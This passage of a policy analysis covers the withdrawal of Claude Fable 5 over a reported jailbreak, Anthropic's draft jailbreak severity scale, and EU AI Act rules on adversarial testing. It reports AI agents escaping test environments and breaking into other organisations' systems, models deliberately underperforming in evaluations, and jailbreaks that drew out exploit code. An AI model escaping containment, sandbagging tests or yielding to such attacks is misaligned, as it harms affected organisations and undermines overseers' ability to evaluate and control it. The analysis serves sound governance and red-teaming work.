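CAISI could publish the kind of attack, the effort it took and whether the weakness remained at release without publishing the working jailbreak prompt, which would help attackers. Companies that take part voluntarily have some reason to want confidentiality, but that does not require CAISI to withhold everything. The case for publishing these details is stronger now that a federal order asks developers for early access to their top models and the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has restricted one of those models over a jailbreak.

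## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the severity scale that followed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on it. The model returned on July 1. A reported jailbreak seems to have prompted the controls, which would make this a rare case of adversarial testing determining whether people could use a model. The dispute led Anthropic to propose a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

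### The launch and the first jailbreak claim

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release without new safeguards, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its classifiers. When the classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

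In its launch post, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks with the classifiers on, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test. The evidence on attackers came from an outside bug bounty, which had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and from outside red teams, which had found none that worked on long agent tasks, though the UK's AISI had made progress towards one. Anthropic added that probably nobody can prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale, and it began keeping all traffic on the model for 30 days to help.

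Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful answers from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. Anthropic said Pliny had worn down the model's own refusals, while the classifiers, which run separately, were still working. It also said that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 (presumably Opus 4.8 had written them) and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

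Both sides could be right, because they defined a jailbreak differently. Pliny counted getting past the model's refusals, while Anthropic counted only getting past the classifiers and obtaining real help with something dangerous. Anthropic's standard is sensible for deciding whether a product is safe to sell, but OpenAI's static jailbreak test, which runs with the classifiers off, would record some of the same behaviour as failures. Only Anthropic had the logs showing which model wrote each answer, so outsiders could not check its account.

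### The order of June 12

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on June 12. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

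Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It had received only verbal evidence, but it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, and it considered the jailbreak narrow and the results minor. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all releases of leading models would halt.

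*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account with a very different one from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and a supplier of its computing power.

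CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) likewise says the order came after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak and disable access immediately. It mentions researchers at several other companies as well as Amazon.

### How much the jailbreak counted

Lutnick didn't give any of this as a reason for the order. The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cites a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. It also finds it odd that a rule about users in a few named countries became a ban on foreign nationals from every country.

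Later official statements add little. In a second letter on June 26, which let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told members of Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI.

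Still, the reported jailbreak very likely triggered the order. Anthropic and Sacks agree on that, though they disagree about nearly everything else. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers.

A jailbreak can't explain the whole order, because it also covered Mythos 5. Vetted users of that model already had its cyber blocks lifted, so they had nothing to jailbreak. The way the two models came back suggests separate concerns. Mythos 5 returned first, to a list of approved organisations, so the issue there was probably who had access. Fable 5 returned only after Anthropic had changed its safeguards.

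Other motives may have played a part. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. These facts make it harder to read the order as a purely technical judgment about one jailbreak, though they don't prove retaliation.

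Amazon's report, the government's risk assessment and CAISI's test results have not been made public. The government hasn't said what degree of jailbreak resistance would have avoided the order, so other developers can't tell how close they are to a similar one.

### What the jailbreak produced, and what changed

Anthropic later said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

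This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because what one team found is only a lower limit on what the method could produce. A better test, which Anthropic doesn't describe, would have used the same method on flaws that other models can't find.

Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the remaining cases may yield information too limited to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the known technique that the classifier was meant to block, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against a new one. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

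Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the government removed a model from the market even though its own testers rated its safeguards highly. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, or attached conditions that Anthropic left out.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of June 30, which ended the licence requirement. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government tests.

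### A voluntary framework that may work as licensing

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The executive order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

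The classified tests measure how capable a model is. The order sets no standard for how well a model's safeguards must resist jailbreaks, although a jailbreak apparently triggered the most drastic federal action so far. The framework may contain such a standard, but the White House has kept the framework secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that decision in August, and Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called it "baffling". In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the companies briefed on the framework were largely relying on memory, and that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release.

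In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner made the full argument earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI limited its June 26 preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and reportedly received a "green light" for the full launch on July 8. Conner argues that a government request was hard to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

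The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a harsh critic of Trump, but Kessler's testimony supports Conner's argument. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". For the leading American developers, a voluntary process backed by that threat works much like licensing, but without the published criteria and way to appeal that a licence normally comes with.

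The threat may be legally weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control and had published three advisory opinions to that effect. On June 23, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible on its face but the facts unclear, and thinks Congress needs to set standards and a process.

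Members of Congress from both parties have raised doubts about how the department acted. Within a week of the order, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter questioning it. At the July hearing, Democrats objected to policy made through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said that it didn't need such a review.

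Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose pre-release access to American models.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic regards the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 as minor because, in its view, they reached only requests that it had blocked as a precaution. This argument depends on how it sets its classifiers. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

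| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
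| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The safety margin consists of the low-risk and benign requests that the classifiers block anyway. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, harm begins at 50, and a jailbreak lowers every request's score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks everything from 50 up, the jailbreak lets through harmful requests that would otherwise score between 50 and 70. If it blocks everything from 30 up, the jailbreak lets through only requests that would otherwise score between 30 and 50, none of which are harmful. A jailbreak that lowered scores by 40 points would still get harmful requests through.

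A larger margin blocks many benign requests when most requests are benign. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 security requests are harmful, and that widening the margin raises the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 99% and the share of benign requests blocked from 2% to 10%. The classifier then stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 7,920 more benign ones, or 198 for each extra harmful request. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are for ransomware, but it isn't if they are mostly for information that any search engine would provide.

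Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, on average. But if one session in 20 involves security or biology, the classifiers could hand over nearly all of those sessions and stay under 5%. Anthropic doesn't give the share of security work that the classifiers block, which is the figure that matters to a security engineer. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that many practitioners complain that the classifiers interfere with legitimate defensive work and research.

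A wider margin also makes more jailbreaks look serious if a tester counts every request that gets past a block, but not if the tester counts only harmful help.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, developers had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, and the government had no agreed threshold for acting. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each jailbreak is scored on four axes.

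| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

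Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak might therefore help only expert hackers but require no prompting skill, or help novice hackers but require skilled prompting.

The evaluator adds the four scores, and the total determines the level:

S = gain + breadth + ease + discoverability

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding the scores for each axis amounts to multiplying the quantities they measure. If each extra point makes a jailbreak k times as serious, a jailbreak with total score S has seriousness proportional to k^S, the product of one factor for each axis. Multiplying is reasonable because a jailbreak that works on ten times as many targets and reaches ten times as many attackers could do about a hundred times the damage.

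But a score of zero contributes a factor of one, so without a further rule, a well-known, effortless jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new would still receive a high total. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when the capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0.

The evaluator may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Reasons for raising it include an especially dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and the possibility of combining the jailbreak with others.

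### Harm enabled, not failures counted

The CJS scale rates a jailbreak by what an attacker could do with it, whereas a compliance rate counts every failure equally. How often the jailbreak works matters mainly because it determines how many retries an attacker needs. A jailbreak that always works but yields only public information is rated CJS-0. One that rarely works could still be rated near the top if it once uncovered an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, which Anthropic lists as a reason to raise the level.

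A total count of jailbreaks doesn't show how serious they are. If each severity level were five times as serious as the one below, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 125 low ones. A developer could publish the number of jailbreaks found at each level and the hours testers spent looking for them.

Anthropic also intends the scale to guide how it responds to jailbreaks. For the most severe class, the company says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so readers can't tell how quickly the company would act on an equally dangerous jailbreak that nobody had used yet.

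### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in very widely used logging software. In two versions of the example, the date is December 2021 and no other tool can find the flaw, so the jailbreak gives attackers something valuable and receives a serious rating. In the third, the date is today and every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

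The model does essentially the same thing in all three cases. A test that counted unsafe answers would score them identically, but the severity rating falls because the tools available to everyone else have improved. This makes sense for deciding what to fix this week. It also makes the ratings less useful for comparing models over time, because a developer's ratings could improve from one year to the next without any change to its safeguards.

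The moving baseline creates a worse problem when several companies use it. Suppose three developers each sell a model that can find a certain class of flaws. Each model adds nothing beyond what the other two provide, so a jailbreak that unlocks this ability rates CJS-0 at all three companies. Yet if all three fixed their jailbreaks, attackers would lose the ability. Including only what rival models provide without a jailbreak in the baseline would largely solve this. It wouldn't help once a model with public weights has the same ability, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

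Similarly, Anthropic's classifiers can come to allow requests they once blocked as rival models improve. They are meant to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow more requests involving flaws those models can find.

### Who does the scoring

If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, the jailbreak in Amazon's report gave little or no capability gain and would rate CJS-0 or not much higher. If Sacks was right that it made a cyber weapon operable, the gain was large. The scale couldn't have settled that argument, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain itself, which is the first axis an evaluator has to rate. But it would have narrowed the dispute from whether Fable 5 was "jailbroken" to whether other available models could do the same things, which both sides could test.

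A company has an obvious interest in the severity rating of a jailbreak of its own model. Researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks to Anthropic through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, and Anthropic reviews them. The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection against bias, because it applies only after someone has chosen the four scores. A zero for capability gain settles the rating, however broad or well known the jailbreak is, and an outside evaluator would need the jailbreak to check that zero. CAISI or AISI could do the scoring confidentially and publish only the four numbers.

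The scale covers only cyber misuse, so it excludes most of what Pliny claimed to have extracted, including material on chemistry and explosives. Extending it to other fields would require new criteria as well as new examples. Anthropic rates a jailbreak as more severe if it helps experts as well as novices, which suits hacking, where skilled criminals are a large part of the threat. In biology, where OpenAI worries most about novices, the same criterion could give a dangerous jailbreak a low score.

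Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. Both Anthropic and Resilient Cyber compare the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum's rating grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are so close to Anthropic's that the proposal probably grew out of the same work. A shared scale would make it easier to compare one developer's "critical" rating with another's, provided that someone other than the developer checks the scores.

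## Adversarial testing in the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union legally requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, whereas developers in Britain and the United States let government testers attack their models voluntarily. Article 55(1) of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to such models. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires providers (companies that put these models on the EU market) to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that providers should do this in particular before a model first goes on the market, with internal or independent testers as appropriate.

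Article 55 does not set an attack budget, describe the attacker or specify a rate that a model must reach. A provider could satisfy the article's wording alone with either a week or a year of red-teaming.

### The code and its signatories

The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Commission, describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. Only one of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, concerns models with systemic risk.

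The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai aren't on the list.

Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, though following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show by "alternative adequate means" that they meet them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, expects these companies to comply with the code's three chapters "another way", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in the EU. If so, the code is the standard even for companies that rejected it.

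Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory goes through five steps:

1. List the systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. Evaluate the model, then estimate how probable and how severe the harm is.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria written down in advance.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards or restrict the model, and start again.
5. Send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market.

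Signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. They must also consider other risks, such as those to public mental health, but they decide whether those are systemic. Many of the compliance rates in system cards, such as those on drug advice or self-harm, may therefore fall outside the code.

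### How the scenarios choose the attacker

Measure 3.2 of the code, on evaluation methods, lists red-teaming as one example alongside question sets, benchmarks, simulations and "human uplift studies", which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. Signatories have to do some open-ended testing, but the wording of this measure alone does not require red-teaming.

Two other provisions make that hard. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test whether they are. Both list jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks (retraining a model until it stops refusing) as examples of such pressure. Measure 5.1 also requires signatories to take their release strategy into account, so refusals good enough for an online service may not be good enough for a model with public weights.

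Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the "misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario. They must also test the model the way people will use it, for example with the same tools. To do this, they may need to fine-tune the model, give it more computing time or change its rate limits. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming in tests.

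This rule is sensible because a novice trying to grow a pathogen and a group of professional hackers call for different tests. But the provider writes the scenarios, so it chooses the attacker, and that choice strongly affects the result. Suppose skilled testers would need an average of 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak in a system, with the same chance of success in every hour.

| Attacker in the provider's scenario | Total effort | Chance of finding a universal jailbreak |
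|---|---|---|
| One person, one working day | 8 hours | 15% |
| One person, one working week | 40 hours | 55% |
| Five people, one month | 800 hours | Over 99.9% |

The safeguards are the same in every row, but a provider that assumes the one-day attacker can report that they will probably hold, while one that assumes the team of five has to report that they won't. Both could have faithfully matched the attacker they assumed, as Appendix 3.2 requires. The AI Office can object that a scenario is unrealistic, but the code doesn't define a standard attacker to compare it with.

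### More testing where more depends on it

Appendix 3.3 comes closest to specifying how much weight adversarial testing should get. The more a signatory's decision to accept a risk depends on its safeguards, the more broadly and deeply it must test them. If a model has too little knowledge to help anyone build a weapon, its resistance to weapons jailbreaks hardly matters. If it has enough, and the provider's argument for release is that classifiers will block the dangerous answers, as it was for Claude Fable 5, that argument depends on the tests of those classifiers.

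The evidence needed grows quickly with this dependence. Suppose a provider can accept a risk of 1 on some scale, and safeguards reduce the risk in proportion to the share of attacks they stop. The last column shows how many independent attacks would all have to fail before the provider could be 95% confident that its safeguards stop the required share.

| Risk without safeguards | Share of attacks the safeguards must stop | Failed attacks needed |
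|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 100 | 99% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

If a long adaptive search counts as a single trial, as Kaur argues, human red teams can't realistically run enough trials for the last row. A provider would then need another kind of argument, for instance that attackers who get past the safeguards would be caught before doing much harm.

Signatories also have to consider whether anyone has bypassed their safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. A provider that reuses last year's classifiers must therefore consider the jailbreaks people found in them.

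None of this sets a pass mark for adversarial testing. The natural place for one would be Measure 4.1, under which signatories define measurable "tiers" of systemic risk and explain how they use them to decide what is acceptable. But the tiers must be defined by the model's capabilities, while other metrics are optional. A signatory must therefore state in measurable terms how capable a model can become before it needs stronger protections, but doesn't have to state how many hours of expert attack those protections should withstand.

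The decision must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that attackers will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards. The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the code doesn't specify its size. It is different from the "safety margin" in Anthropic's classifiers.

There are good reasons not to write a pass rate into a code like this. A rate means little without an attack budget, developers would tune their models to any fixed public test, and a threshold chosen in July 2025 would probably be out of date by now. Without one, however, "sufficiently robust" is very hard to enforce, because a provider can decide what it means after seeing the results. A compromise would be to treat robustness as the code already treats capability. Each provider would choose its own threshold, write it down before testing and defend it to the AI Office.

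### The attacker the code does define

The code is much more specific about theft of the model itself. Under Measure 6.1, signatories must set a "Security Goal" that names the threat actors their security measures are meant to stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines the latter as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no prior access to the target.

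The definition is hard to meet if this attacker is looking for jailbreaks. Ten people working 160 hours a month for three months would put in 4,800 hours, about 65 times as long as Trajectory Labs spent on Claude Fable 5.1. Safeguards would have an even chance of surviving that only if testers of the same skill needed about 6,900 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's experts have often needed only hours, although some had special access.

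The drafters specified an attacker for theft but not for jailbreaks. One reason may be that probably no leading model would meet a similar standard for jailbreaks. Another may be that a provider can often patch a jailbreak but cannot recover stolen weights. Attackers also vary more across misuse risks than they do for theft.

Still, these arguments only count against fixing one attacker for every jailbreak test, and Measure 6.1 mostly requires providers to name the attacker they have in mind. A signatory could state the skill, access and time it assumes the attacker has in each misuse scenario, and a reader could then judge whether a test matched those assumptions.

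### Outside evaluators and the exemptions

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. The external evaluators must be experts in the risk and can't depend on the provider financially or operationally. Being paid for a test presumably doesn't disqualify a red-teaming firm, but a firm that gets most of its income from one developer might have trouble qualifying.

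Under the code, internal and external teams should get enough access, staff, computing power and time. Depending on the risk, that access can include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This is the closest the code comes to setting an attack budget, though the period also covers designing tests, fixing bugs and analysing results. By comparison, AISI's interim results on Fable 5 came after little more than two days.

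Signatories can do without external evaluators in two cases, one of which is when they searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. In that case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't matter. The provider must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference, including in safeguards, that could reasonably make the model riskier. This is a weak spot in the code, because the benchmarks measure capability much more than resistance to jailbreaks. A model could be no more capable than its predecessor but much easier to jailbreak, and a provider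 that hadn't tested for this might not know.

The earlier model can also be one that was on the market before the code came out, even if it has not been through the code's full process, provided the signatory knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. These exemptions reduce the work for small variants of old models, but a new flagship model will rarely qualify.

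Testing is meant to continue after release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". Signatories can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. These terms may help independent jailbreak researchers more than any of the pre-release provisions.

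### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe how the provider ran and scored each test and what access and resources the testers had. Under Measure 7.3, it must also compare the risk when all safeguards are in place with the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning skilled testers have drawn out as much of its capability as they can.

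That comparison shows how much of the case for release depends on the safeguards, but it covers only the model with all of them and with none. If a model has trained refusals, a classifier and account checks, the code doesn't expressly require a separate figure for each. This matters because strong outer safeguards can hide weaknesses in the model itself, as SecureBio found with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. A provider that had tested the model with only some safeguards in place would have to report the result if it was relevant, but a provider that hadn't run the test would have nothing to report.

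For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of the test inputs and the model's outputs. Five samples are far too few to check a failure rate. If a model fails on 1% of attacks, five samples have about a 5% chance of including a failure. They are much more useful for spotting a bad test. In the translation jailbreak that Nguyen and colleagues checked by hand, 31 of 50 answers only repeated the request, so five random samples would have included at least one of these about 99% of the time.

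The AI Office can ask for more samples. Providers must also send any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, which would surely include one showing a successful universal jailbreak.

Under Measure 7.2, the provider has to explain why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop being true. For example, a provider could write that its explanation would no longer hold if someone published a universal jailbreak that worked on long agent tasks. If that then happened, the provider would have to update the report. The provider also has to describe whether and how the external evaluators influenced the decision to go ahead, which is the information most often missing from system cards.

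Providers have no fixed deadline for reporting a jailbreak that hasn't yet led to harm. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*), and the code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. But an update to the Model Report is due only within "a reasonable amount of time".

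The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and signatories can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would help attackers. They don't have to publish a jailbreak rate, an attack budget or a threat model.

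The large developers publish more than this minimum in their system cards. Google's title for its Gemini 4 document, "Safety & Security Report", closely resembles the code's full name for the Model Report, so the two are presumably related. OpenAI and Anthropic still call theirs system cards. Outsiders can't compare any of these documents with the version sent to the AI Office, so they can't tell whether the office received better evidence on jailbreaks or the same figures with more annexes.

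### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can request documents, demand access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes private "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step, with the formal powers available if dialogue isn't enough.

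The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the AI Office asked developers what access outside evaluators had, what the developers did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

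The answers would show the AI Office how much red-team findings influence a release, which outsiders can rarely see. It hasn't published them.

The most visible enforcement has concerned a different problem, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of their test environments over the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), relaying reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office had judged the documents the companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports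 that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

These cases concern what agents did on their own, not whether a user could jailbreak them. They could still matter for adversarial testing because the Act's scope is disputed. The Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, which lawyers have questioned. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure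 to assess risks during internal research.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have little authority over how safely developers run their tests. It could still examine whether the test results justified releasing a model, since providers have to assess systemic risks for any model they put on the market. No public decision has yet addressed that question, so "sufficiently robust" remains undefined both in the written rules and in their enforcement.

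### Can the AI Office check what it receives?

Uuk describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

The most serious criticism of the code's approach to adversarial testing is that the provider writes the scenarios, sets the criteria, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Each step may be reasonable, but a provider that made a convenient choice at every one could badly underestimate the danger without making a false statement in its Model Report.

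The Commission can test models itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, lets it demand access to a model through an API, to the source code and weights, and to the machines that host the model. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and for more. The provider can't impose restrictions that substantially hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test models, and it must consider whether they had a contract with any provider concerned in at least the previous 12 months.

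This goes well beyond what AISI or the American center can require. It also addresses a complaint the Future of Life Institute (2026) made in April, that outside testing through an API alone can miss some systemic risks. The institute's example was an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, which had warned that its setup wouldn't reliably detect deliberate underperformance by the model. An evaluator with access to the weights and internal reasoning has a better chance of detecting such underperformance.

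The Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that would trace its access, if the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. This makes the results more reliable, because a developer that could watch the attacks might patch those particular ones before the results came out. But some safeguards work by monitoring accounts over time. If disabling the logs also disables that monitoring, the Commission will learn how well the model and its classifiers resist attack but not how quickly the provider would have caught the attacker. It would need a separate test, from ordinary accounts, to measure that.

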